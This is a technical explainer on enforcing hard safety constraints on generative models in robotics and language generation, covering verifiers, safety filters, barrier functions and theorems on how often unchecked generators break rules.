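# Enforcing hard safety constraints on generative models with separate verifiers or filters

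## What a hard constraint is, and what generators, verifiers and filters do

Generative models, or generators, are machine-learning systems that learn from a large collection of examples and then produce new outputs by random sampling. They are best known for producing text and images, but engineers also use them to propose robot motions, driving paths and control plans. Some rules in that work allow no exceptions. For example, a robot arm must not strike the person beside it, and a car must not drive into a wall. Training can make a generator very likely to follow such a rule, but guaranteeing that the rule is followed may require a second component, built separately, that checks or corrects what the generator proposes.

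### Hard, soft and chance constraints

Control engineers write a safety rule as an inequality, c(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the system (positions, speeds and so on), u is the action, and c(x, u) is positive exactly when the system breaks the rule. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes three levels of strictness. A hard constraint requires the inequality to hold at every time step, for every rule and under every disturbance. A chance constraint requires only that the probability of a violation stay at or below a stated number, such as 1%. A soft constraint makes violations rarer, by penalizing them in the objective or capping their average size, but doesn't guarantee any limit on their probability. One machine often has constraints at different levels. Limits on what a motor can deliver are typically hard, while limits on where the robot may go are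 sometimes soft.

The specification is the precise written form of the rule. If it requires a robot to stay 30 centimetres away from every detected person, the robot can satisfy it and still run into someone the sensors missed.

Designers sometimes settle for less than a hard constraint because a hard guarantee can be mathematically impossible. Statistical models of a robot's motion often assign some probability, however small, to errors of any size. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) points out that under such a model, no controller can bring the probability of failure to zero. A hard guarantee therefore depends on an assumed bound, such as a maximum wind speed or payload mass. Hard constraints also reduce performance. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions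 in driving or voltage limits in power grids, and warns that they require accurate models and a tolerance for cautious behaviour. A constraint can stay soft if the machine recovers from violations, as it does from a slight overshoot in speed.

A chance constraint must specify a scope as well as a probability. A 1% limit on the probability of violation may apply to each time step or to the whole run, and these are very different guarantees. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies the limit to the whole run, requiring all constraints to hold together over the entire predicted trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε. The calculated probability is only as accurate as the state estimate and motion model used to compute it.

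A soft constraint can sometimes act like a hard one. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each step, with a penalty for any constraint violation. If the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no misleading local optima) and the penalty is large enough, the controller finds the same answer as it would under a hard constraint whenever a violation-free answer exists, and violates the constraint only when none does. A penalty used to train a neural network does not have this effect, because it shapes average behaviour over the training data and does not check individual outputs.

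### Why control concerns future states

A hard constraint on a finished image or molecule applies to the image or molecule itself. *HardFlow* (2025) uses the term this way, for conditions that a sample must meet to count as valid. An action is harder to judge because its consequences arrive later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it still satisfies a constraint against collisions. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and even with very good brakes it needs about 100 metres to stop.

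So control theory works with two sets. The safe set contains all states that meet the constraint now. An invariant set is a part of the safe set with an extra property: from every state in it, some available action leads to a next state that is also in it. Apply the property again and again, and the system can stay there forever. For a car that approaches a wall head-on at speed v, at distance d and with maximum deceleration a, the safe set is d > 0, while the states with d > v²/2a form an invariant set, since from any of them full braking stops the car in time. (Names vary. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for the smaller one.)

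The formula also shows that an invariant set is valid only for a particular machine with particular brakes. If a wet road halves a, the stopping distance doubles, and the machine can no longer stop in time from some states that were safe on a dry road. Control barrier functions also depend on a model of the motion. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is non-negative on an invariant set and gives a test for whether an action keeps the system inside that set.

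### How a generator produces an output

Autoregressive models, the usual kind of language model, build an output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats. Operators can change the probabilities with the "temperature" setting, which flattens or sharpens them but leaves every token with some chance, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. They can also use truncation, which discards the least probable tokens, for example by keeping only the most probable ones that together make up 90 or 95% of the total probability. But a forbidden token may be quite probable in its context, so truncation can fail to remove it.

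Diffusion models instead learn to reverse a fixed procedure that gradually corrupts training examples into noise, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so coarse structure appears early and fine detail late. A flow model does the same job with a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed of travel at each point on the way from noise to data. The training program mixes an example A with random noise ε as (1 − τ)ε + τA, for some τ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the example. In standard flow sampling, according to *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), randomness comes only from the starting noise, while a stochastic diffusion sampler adds fresh noise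 along the way. An engineer who has saved the starting noise and the inputs can therefore replay a bad flow sample.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, using methods from both families. According to *Physical AI*, some divide each dimension of an action into bins, often 256 of them, and predict the bins as tokens. Others attach a diffusion or flow module that produces real-valued commands. Most current models generate a chunk, meaning a sequence of consecutive actions, at once. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model of 552 billion parameters. Its action module starts from Gaussian noise and takes four steps along the learned velocity to produce a chunk of 16 actions for LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. The robot executes eight of them before the model plans again, so checking such a chunk requires predicting where eight consecutive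 commands will take the arm.

None of these basic procedures includes a check that the output obeys a rule. If all of a generator's training examples obey a rule, most of its outputs will too, because the outputs resemble the examples.

### Three places to enforce a rule

Engineers can change the sampling itself. Guidance adds a term to the velocity field that steers the sample towards a desired property. This is a soft method because it makes the property more likely without guaranteeing it. Projection moves the sample to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, either at the end or after each sampling step. *HardFlow* describes projection as the predominant approach to hard constraints in diffusion and flow models, but argues against applying it to unfinished samples, because a sample that violates the constraint midway might have ended up valid, and better than the projected one,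 if left alone. For text, the program can set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before sampling each token.

A different design leaves the sampling alone and uses a verifier to judge the finished output. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a function that takes a context and a candidate and returns a score. The context holds the observations and the goal, and the candidate may be anything from one chunk of actions to a whole policy. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a verdict, which can be a false accept that lets an unsafe proposal through or a false reject that blocks a safe one. Some systems only rank several candidates and take the best, which gives no protection when all of them are unsafe. After a rejection, the system can draw another sample or hand over to a fallback controller, a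 simple trusted routine such as emergency braking. The verifier has to reject early enough for the fallback to work, for example while there is still room to brake.

Unlike a verifier, a safety filter can change the action. In the scheme of Hobbs and colleagues, it receives the current state and the desired action and outputs the action that the machine will carry out. The output must first be safe, and then as close as possible to the desired action. Some filters switch to a backup controller. Others minimise the squared distance between the desired and executed actions while keeping the next state inside an invariant set.

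Suppose a generator outputs a command to move an arm ten centimetres towards a person, but only the first six centimetres are safe. A constrained sampler would have generated a different motion from the start, a verifier would reject the command, and a minimal filter would shorten the movement to six centimetres.

### What "separate" can mean

Much of the appeal of verifiers and filters is that they are separate from the generator, but "separate" can mean several things. At a minimum, it means separate code. Hobbs and colleagues stress that their mechanism works without any knowledge of how the main controller functions. Engineers can verify the filter once and keep the result when they replace the controller, and the filter is generally simpler to verify because it doesn't have to perform a task well. Some verifiers are not separate even in this minimal sense. Wan and colleagues describe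 a "model-intrinsic" family that bases its verdicts on signals the policy already computes, such as its uncertainty, and those signals describe the model more than the task.

A learned verifier may have its own code and still share its training data with the generator. The same inputs will then be unfamiliar to both under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a component was trained or calibrated on and the data it encounters in use. If no recording in the training data contains a child on a scooter, agreement between the two about one is little evidence that they are right. *Physical AI* makes the general point that when a generator and an evaluator share the same assumptions, their repeated agreement does not establish better knowledge of the world.

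A verifier may also share sensors with the generator. If both rely on the same camera and glare hides a pedestrian from it, the verifier will miss the pedestrian even if its logic is flawless, whereas a radar might have detected them. The same team may also build both components. If the team misunderstands the specification, it can make the same mistake in both, and its own tests may well pass. In practice, a system can have one of these kinds of separation without the others, so calling a checker "independent" means little unless we know what it shares with the generator.

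### Why a small error rate is not a guarantee

If a robot needs ten plans a second and its generator breaks a rule in one plan out of 10,000, it will average 3.6 violations over the 36,000 plans it makes in an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in that hour is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^36,000, or about 97%. In practice, bad plans tend to cluster, because plans made a tenth of a second apart start from nearly the same scene. Clustering lowers the 97% but doesn't change the average. The risk accumulates in the same way when a model generates text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives an example with a 3% chance of an implausible token at each draw, which makes at least one nearly certain over 500 tokens.

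To bring the hourly risk down to 1%, the generator could produce at most one violation in about 3.6 million plans. Commercial aviation has a much stricter standard. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one in a billion flight hours for "extremely improbable" failures, which at ten plans a second means one violation in 36 trillion plans. A verifier that lets through one in a hundred unsafe plans would cut the original 97% hourly risk to about 3.5%, if that rate holds for this generator's unsafe plans. This large reduction would still fall far short of a hard constraint.

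*Physical AI* notes that after N independent trials without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N. After an hour of 36,000 plans without a violation, the bound is about one violation in 12,000 plans. A generator with exactly that rate would still have a 95% chance of a violation in the next hour. Supporting the aviation figure by testing alone would take about three billion hours without an incident, or some 340,000 years on a single machine.

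### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof does not depend on a count of trials, because it covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. Wan and colleagues rank the methods by how much one verdict covers. A proof of invariance covers every trajectory that the modelled dynamics can produce, while a check on reachable states covers only the plans that someone has analysed. A proof cannot establish that the real machine matches the model, or that the software matches what the theorem describes. For one filter that Wan and colleagues discuss, the theorem applies to an exact mathematical function, but the experiments used a neural network that approximates it and skipped the step that would have verified the approximation.

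A statistical guarantee allows some errors but limits how often they occur. Conformal prediction, a common method, runs a predictor on held-out cases with known outcomes, records the errors and uses, say, their 95th percentile as a safety margin. The true outcome then falls within that margin of the prediction in about 95% of new cases, regardless of the predictor. This holds as long as the new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, a condition that distribution shift violates.

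Experiments measure how a complete system behaved, including the parts no theorem describes, on the tasks and disturbances the researchers chose. A simulator allows many trials and reports the exact position of every object, while a real robot has to estimate positions from its sensors, so a filter that never fails in simulation may fail on hardware because of effects the simulator left out. Deployment records and accident investigations cover conditions nobody selected, and they can reveal hazards missing from the specification. They are a poor basis for estimating accident rates, because serious accidents are few, operators change the software between them, and the hours of exposure are often uncertain.

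## Mathematical limits on a generator without a checker

Even when every training example obeys a rule, many generators will provably break it with some probability if nothing checks their outputs. It is harder to determine how large that probability is, and the available proofs differ greatly in how much information they give about it.

### Generators that can produce anything

A language model turns its token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives a token with score zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability in every context. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. The model can therefore produce any text, including forbidden ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*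 (2023) treats this as obvious and concludes that the error rate is the thing to study.

A similar argument works for diffusion models. In the standard mathematical description, each denoising step draws its result from a Gaussian (a bell curve, in as many dimensions as the output has) centred on the network's prediction. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) point out in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* that if the last step also draws from a Gaussian, the density of the output is an average of Gaussians, each of which is positive everywhere. Every open region (roughly, any region with some volume) then has a positive probability, so a model that generates arm movements has some chance of generating one that hits someone.

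But "positive" can mean extremely small. Bhosale and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the density at a point outside the data, which depends on the model's score (the gradient of the log density). If the score's length never exceeds S and the score changes by at most M per unit of distance, the density at distance r from the data is at least C·exp(−Sr − Mr²/2), where C is the lowest density on the edge of the data region. With S = 10 and M = 100, the bound is 22% of C at a distance of 0.1 and about 10⁻²⁶ of C at a distance of 1. A generator can have full support, meaning that no region is impossible for it, and still never produce an output in a distant unsafe region in the lifetime of any machine.

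### Samplers that escape the argument

The proof for diffusion models needs noise in the last step, but the usual algorithm leaves it out. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), the final step outputs the network's prediction without adding noise, and *Generative Models* (2026) still presents the algorithm this way. The output is then a fixed function of the last noisy state. That state can take any value, but the function may not be able to produce every output.

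This doesn't make the generator safe, because nothing ensures that the outputs it can't produce are the unsafe ones. If even one value of the last noisy state leads to the interior of an unsafe region, a continuous network will send a neighbourhood of that value there too, and that neighbourhood has positive probability. The same reasoning applies to a flow model, with the starting noise in place of the last noisy state.

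*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes how truncation gives every discarded token a probability of exactly zero, so a truncated language model cannot produce some texts. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) shows when these include all the texts that could never occur in the true distribution of language. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a factor of e^δ. The tokens that can come next then have a total model probability of at least e^−δ, which leaves at most 1 − e^−δ for all the impossible tokens. A sampler that keeps only tokens with a probability above 1 − e^−δ will therefore never pick an impossible one.

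If the model may give some tokens half their true probability, the threshold is 50%, so at most one token can pass and often none will. The value of δ is also unknown, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues derive a bound on δ from the model's own output, but inserting that bound into their condition raises the threshold so high that no token in a vocabulary of three or more can pass. The true distribution of human text also contains plenty that a safety rule would forbid. Methods that set the probability of rule-breaking tokens to zero, whatever the model predicts, avoid this problem but need their own proofs.

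### A continuous map has to cross the gap

Some generators turn Gaussian noise into an output in a single pass through a network. The best-known are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs). For these generators, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a quantitative lower bound that depends on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs.

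Imagine a car that must pass a post on the left or on the right. We can reduce the problem to one dimension, the car's sideways position, with two safe regions and an unsafe gap of width d between them. The generator should choose each side equally often. In the simplest case the noise is a single number z, with low values leading left and high values leading right. Somewhere in between, the output has to cross the gap, because a continuous map cannot jump. The map stretches distances by at most L, so the crossing takes up an interval of z at least d/L long. And because the two sides are equally likely, that interval sits symmetrically around zero, where the bell curve is highest. Its probability is at least

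2Φ(d/2L) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The theorem of Salmona and colleagues yields the same bound for noise of any dimension.

With d = 1 and L = 10, at least 4% of the outputs land in the gap. With L = 100, the figure is 0.4%. For small d/L the bound is roughly 0.4·d/L, so each tenfold reduction in violations requires a network ten times as steep, and only a map with a jump can bring the bound to zero. The earlier example of ten plans a second needed a rate of one violation in 3.6 million plans to keep the hourly risk at 1%. With d = 1, that rate would require an L of about 1.4 million.

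A one-pass generator can still obey the rule by giving up one of its safe options. If it always passes on the left, it never has to cross. If it passes on the right only 1% of the time, the crossing moves into the thin tail of the bell curve, and for L = 10 the bound drops to about 0.3%.

Both outcomes appeared when Salmona and colleagues trained small models on 50,000 points from two equal Gaussians of width 1, centred for example at −10 and 10. The VAE scattered many points between the two peaks. The GAN scattered few but lost parts of the peaks. When the researchers held its Lipschitz constant to 1 with a common stabilising technique, it concentrated on one peak. Both models put about as little probability in the middle as the theorem allows for their values of L. For peaks at −10 and 10, the researchers' other theorem shows that an exact match would need an L of at least e⁵⁰, or about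 5 × 10²¹.

On the same data, a diffusion model put less probability between the peaks than the GAN, even though the diffusion model's network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. The likely explanation is that a diffusion model runs its network many times, and the stretching factors can multiply. Twenty passes that each double a distance multiply it by about a million. The theorem still holds for the whole chain of steps, but it is a weak constraint when L is that large. In practice, the researchers found that diffusion models avoided this limit, at least on two peaks and on images of the handwritten digits 3 and 7. The model kept the digits apart but got their proportions wrong.

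Fast samplers lose some of this advantage. Suppose a flow model takes four steps, as ScaleVLA's action module does, and each step stretches distances at most tenfold, a figure chosen only for illustration. The whole map then has an L of at most 10,000, and for d = 1 the bound is one output in 25,000. Taking more steps doesn't remove the problem entirely if the flow is invertible. Salmona and colleagues cite a result by Cornish and colleagues that the support of an invertible flow, the set of outputs it can produce, has the same topological shape as the support of its noise. Gaussian noise has connected support, so such a flow can't have two separate safe regions as its support.

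### Diffusion models between the modes

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. Some fell between the peaks, where there was no training data. The researchers call this mode interpolation, a mode being a peak of the distribution. In a second test, with 25 peaks in a square grid, the stray samples lay only between nearest neighbouring peaks.

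The cause seems to be the learned score. Between two separate peaks, the true score jumps sharply from pointing towards one to pointing towards the other. A neural network learns a smoothed version of this jump, so some samples get stuck halfway. When Aithal and colleagues ran the same sampler with the true score in place of the network, the stray samples disappeared. There were also fewer of them with more training data, more sampling steps, or a wider gap between the peaks. Under the one-pass bound, by contrast, a wider gap forces more probability into the middle.

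Models generate invalid samples much more often in higher dimensions. Bhosale and colleagues found that about 52 samples in a million fell outside the support for three one-dimensional peaks, compared with 1.2% for a two-dimensional grid. When they trained a model on pictures of legal chess positions and checked its output with a chess program, 71% of the boards were illegal. With a second model, which works on a compressed version of the image, 11.7% were illegal. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on simple images in which each shape (triangle, square or pentagon) appears at most once, and about 5% of the images it generated contained the same shape twice.

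These papers count every sample outside the training support as an error, or "hallucination". A hard constraint is usually more lenient, since a new robot motion can still be safe. If all the training data satisfy the constraint, the off-support rate is an upper limit on the violation rate. The chessboard results are an exception because they measure violations of the rule itself. All of these are small research models, so I would not apply their percentages to a robot policy. The mechanism does carry over, because any smooth network that has to imitate a jump will turn it into a gradual change.

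Several repairs reduce the error rate, but none brings it to zero. Bhosale and colleagues changed the training objective to favour a sharper score, which cut illegal chessboards from 71% to 56% in the first model and from 11.7% to 9.3% in the second. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, steered each sampling step towards whichever class the unfinished image most resembled, without changing the model. This cut errors by 74% and 73% on two sets of shapes and by 45% on images of hands. Bhosale and colleagues achieved the lowest rates for a complicated dataset by working in a loop: they generated 15,000 images of playing cards, discarded the invalid ones, added the rest to the training data and trained again. After six rounds the error rate had dropped from 8% to 1.1%, but this method relies on a checker.

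In theory, a diffusion model can stay exactly on the support of its data. *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds* (Pidstrigach, 2022) studied an idealised sampler that runs in continuous time. When the data fill only a thin part of the space, the true score grows without limit in the last moments of sampling and pulls every sample onto that part, overwhelming any bounded error in the network. In one demonstration, the data lay on a circle and the sampler used the true score plus a constant error. The samples still landed on the circle, though unevenly.

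A real network learns from a finite list of examples. The same theorem implies that if such a network's error stays bounded, it can only reproduce those examples. To generate anything new, its error has to be unbounded, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that its samples stay on the support. A generator that only replays approved motions might be acceptable in a fixed factory cell, but in a changing scene, a previously safe motion can cause a collision.

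### Rules that need precision

A rule can also relate two parts of an output. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether diffusion models learn such rules, using drawings of a sun, a pole and its shadow. The coarse rule was that the sun and the shadow must be on opposite sides of the pole. The fine rule was that the centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow must lie on a line. Three other tasks used rectangles, circles and squares with similar pairs of rules. Every training image obeyed both rules for its task.

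The models learned the coarse rules almost perfectly, with a single violation across all four tasks, but they learned the fine rules much less well. Each fine rule ties two quantities together, and R² measures how closely a straight line fits them, with 1 being perfect. R² was close to 1 for training images, but for generated images it was 0.85 in the shadow task and 0.57 in the task with circles, where the radius of one had to be √2 times that of the other. Only ten generated shadow images came within 1% of the correct ratio. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and moving the end of a ten-pixel line by one pixel changes its length by 10%, so this count overstates the error. Larger training sets, higher resolution and more modern architectures led to the same conclusion. Between 25% and 42% of the images also failed a more basic test, because the program that measured them could not find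 the right number of objects.

Han and colleagues also prove that a simple two-layer network, trained in the usual way, keeps a constant error on such a rule. I don't think the theorem shows much about real models, for which the experiments are better evidence. The network in the theorem processes each patch of the image separately, so it corrects one patch without access to the other patch that the rule involves. Real image networks combine information from the whole picture.

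A generator whose output has a density will violate an exact equation with probability one, because the outputs that satisfy the equation form a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. For example, two robot arms carrying a rigid tray must keep their grippers a fixed distance apart, and such a generator will miss that exact distance. Engineers therefore allow a tolerance, which turns the line into a thin band. The failure rate is then the probability that the generator's output falls outside the band.

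### What safe training data guarantees

If the training distribution is entirely safe and the generator is within total variation distance ε of it, the generator's output is unsafe with probability at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event, and the training distribution gives unsafe outputs probability zero. The distance alone cannot give a better bound, because a generator that matches the training distribution except for moving ε of its probability from safe outputs to unsafe ones is also at distance ε.

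This bound is probably the best formal reason to expect good behaviour from a well-trained generator, but it is hard to use. Training doesn't measure ε. It minimises an average error on noisy examples or predicted tokens, and converting that error into a total variation distance takes further assumptions. The bound is also an average over situations. With ε = 0.1%, a driving model could fail every time in a type of scene that makes up 0.1% of the data. If that type of scene becomes common after deployment, the bound no longer applies to the situations the car encounters.

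When a rule is exact, a bound on the violation rate based on total variation distance can become useless. Pidstrigach notes that distances of this kind are informative only when the two distributions overlap, and otherwise take their maximum value. If the training data satisfy an equation exactly and the generator's output has a density, the total variation distance is 1, so the bound allows every output to violate the equation.

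Even where the distance can shrink, theory guarantees only slow progress. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) lists an earlier result for diffusion models in which the bound on the distance falls roughly as n^(−1/(d+5)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of underlying dimensions of the data. At that rate, halving the bound for data with seven dimensions takes about 2¹², or 4,096, times as many examples. Real models may learn much faster, since this is an upper bound, but it can't guarantee the small values that a safety case would need.

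### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

For language models there is a sharper result, which links a model's rate of errors to how well its own probabilities tell valid outputs from invalid ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contain no errors at all. They then set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model takes the test through a simple rule: accept an output if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. The theorem is

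error rate of the generator ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the outputs that the rule accepts and their total probability under the training distribution.

To prove this, suppose the rule wrongly accepts a fraction f of all errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must generate errors at least a fraction f of the time. Suppose the rule also wrongly rejects a fraction g of the valid training outputs. A calibrated model gives rejected outputs about as much probability as the training data do, which is g. At most |V| of the rejected outputs are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the two parts gives a lower bound of f + g − |V|/|E| − δ on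 the model's error rate, and f + g is twice the error rate on the test because the test is half valid and half invalid.

The theorem is strongest for facts like birthdays. Dates of birth follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it never saw, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Kalai and colleagues show that for such facts, the share appearing exactly once in the training data sets a floor for the error rate, apart from some correction terms. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% wrong. The corrections matter for small datasets, since they lower the 20% floor to about 18% with 100 million training examples and to about 8% with one million.

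Safety rules usually do follow a pattern, which makes the theorem weaker for them. Suppose there are 100 unsafe plans for every safe one and the model is well calibrated. If its probabilities misclassify 3% of the test cases, at least 5% of the plans it generates must be unsafe. If they misclassify 0.5%, the lower bound is zero. When at least half of all possible plans are safe, the theorem gives practically no information. It shows that a calibrated generator can't generate well if it is bad at separating valid from invalid outputs, not that every generator has a high violation rate.

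The classifier in the theorem is the generator itself with a threshold on its probabilities, so the theorem is not an argument for separate verifiers, even though it makes classification look easier than generation. A separate verifier trained on the same text would have no more information about birthdays than the generator. It gains an advantage when it has information that the generator lacks, such as a register of births or, for a robot, a measured distance to the nearest person.

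The floor also applies only to calibrated models, which are mostly "base" models that have had only the first stage of training. The usual training objective pushes δ towards zero, but later training can raise it again. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never errs because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The floor doesn't apply to this system because it is badly calibrated as a model of language. A robot could similarly stop whenever it is unsure, which works for an arm on a table but much less well for a car in the fast lane.

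### Can the remaining probability be negligible?

One objection to these limits is that a generator doesn't need a zero probability of breaking a rule, because one violation in 10²⁰ outputs would not matter in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) supports this objection with a proof about language models. No model can be right on every one of infinitely many inputs, but with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can be made as small as we like, whatever the correct answers and the distribution of inputs.

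The objection succeeds against the full-support argument, which gives no useful lower bound on the violation rate. It is also fairly strong against the other results, because the Lipschitz bound becomes tiny for a steep enough map, and the theorem of Kalai and colleagues gives no positive lower bound on the error rate for rules that a model can learn well. None of these proofs rules out a generator with a violation rate below one in a billion.

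The objection gives no way to tell whether a particular generator is that good. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves that a suitable combination of data and algorithm exists, but explicitly leaves open whether anyone could assemble it. The total variation bound has the same weakness because ε is unknown. The remaining option is testing, but confirming a very low failure rate often takes an infeasible number of trials. A failure rate is also negligible only relative to a distribution of inputs. Rare failures can become regular when someone searches for inputs that cause them, or when the generator encounters a road layout that the training data hardly covered.

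Even with unlimited data, a generator may be able to make its errors extremely rare without ever being able to stop making them. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study an idealised learner that sees more and more examples of an unknown language and has to keep producing new valid sentences. Under the strict standard, it may make only finitely many errors, so it must eventually stop making them. Under a looser standard, it may keep making errors forever as long as their long-run rate is zero, as it would be if they came only at the 10th, 100th and 1,000th sentence and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that, for some collections of languages, a learner can meet the looser standard but not the strict one.

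## Proofs for constraints enforced during sampling

If engineers can write a rule as a formula in advance, they can build it into the sampling process without changing the trained network. A program corrects the unfinished sample or rules out some of its next moves. Several of these methods come with a proof that every finished sample obeys the rule, but the proofs make different assumptions, and the program used in practice sometimes differs from the one the proof covers.

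### Guidance and projection

Guidance is a soft method and comes with no proof, because the network's own prediction can outweigh the push towards the safe set. In *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested guidance in a simulated maze with two extra obstacles. They recorded the deepest point that any path reached in each obstacle over 100 runs, on a scale where 0 is the obstacle's edge and −1 its centre. Without guidance, the values were −0.98 and −0.89. With guidance, they were −0.79 and −0.98, and the average task score fell from 1.60 to 0.38.

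The proof for projection is immediate, because a successful projection always returns a point in the safe set. But projection requires a solver to find the nearest safe point, which is routine only when the safe set is convex. The free space around several obstacles is not convex, so the solver can return a poor solution or fail.

Projecting only the finished sample may give a result unlike anything the model would generate. Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, project after every step instead. When they sampled from a two-dimensional Gaussian with a disc cut out, most of the projected samples ended up on the edge of the disc. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, saw a similar side effect in bedroom pictures whose lower third had to be dark.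 Projection at every step produced what looked like a strip of black tape across the picture.

*DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) builds on the objection in *HardFlow* to projecting unfinished samples. At each step, the network predicts the finished plan, and a solver finds a nearby plan that obeys the rule. The program then shifts the noisy sample by a scaled-down version of the difference between the two plans. After the last step it returns the solver's plan, so the output obeys the rule whenever that last solve succeeds. The earlier steps add nothing to this guarantee, but in tests with up to 20 robots sharing a space, the method produced more rule-abiding plans than projecting only the finished sample.

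### SafeDiffuser

Control engineers normally use barrier functions to keep a moving machine inside an invariant set. Xiao and colleagues apply them to a diffusion model's sampling steps, treating the path from noise to finished plan as the motion to control. Each waypoint has a barrier value b, which is negative inside an obstacle. The starting noise usually violates the constraint, so the method has to move every waypoint out of the obstacles before sampling ends and keep it out. Xiao and colleagues call this property finite-time diffusion invariance.

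The method requires b to rise towards a small positive target γ at a rate of at least ε(γ − b). At each step, a quadratic program (optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) finds the smallest change to the model's step that meets this condition. The gap γ − b then shrinks at least exponentially, and at most a fraction e^(−εN) of it remains after N steps. If γ is at least as large as the remaining gap, b can't be negative at the end. The maze experiment used N = 256, ε = 1 and γ = 0.01, so the remaining fraction is about 10⁻¹¹¹.

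The positive target fixed a weakness in an earlier version by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), also titled *SafeDiffuser*, which set the target at b = 0. An exponential approach gets closer to its target without ever reaching it, so the proof relied on a random jump to move the waypoint across the boundary, and the theorem guaranteed invariance only "with almost probability 1". The worst maze values were a few ten-millionths below zero, which the researchers attributed to computation errors or the gaps between steps. With the target at 0.01, the worst value in 100 runs was 0.010.

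A path can obey the rule at every waypoint and still be unusable. A waypoint can get stuck on the edge of an obstacle while its neighbours move on, which leaves a jump in the path. With the basic method, this happened in every maze plan. Xiao and colleagues offer two variants, one that relaxes the rule until the last ten sampling steps and one that starts with a tiny obstacle and lets it grow. With these variants, 36% to 48% of plans still had at least one stuck waypoint. The straight line between two permitted waypoints may also cut through the obstacle, because the theorem covers only the waypoints. Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between them to a lower-level controller.

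The theorem for the growing-obstacle variant requires the obstacle to reach full size by the last step, but the formula in the experiment stops at 0.993 instead of the required 1. The worst measured value was still positive, at 0.003.

### Constrained Langevin sampling

Each step of Langevin sampling moves a sample slightly towards higher probability, then adds noise. Zhang and colleagues treat a diffusion sampler as a process of this kind and penalise violations with a weight λ. Each step also moves the sample in the direction that reduces the violation, by an amount proportional to λ, and λ rises as long as the samples violate the rule on average. The sampler doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem, so a step in the smaller of two mazes took 1.7 milliseconds, compared with 11 for projection and 121 for SafeDiffuser.

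The guarantee is much weaker than the one for projection. Under the theorem, the procedure converges to a local optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity. At that optimum, the violation g is at most zero on average. If half the plans break a limit by one unit and the other half stay one unit inside it, the average is zero and the condition holds.

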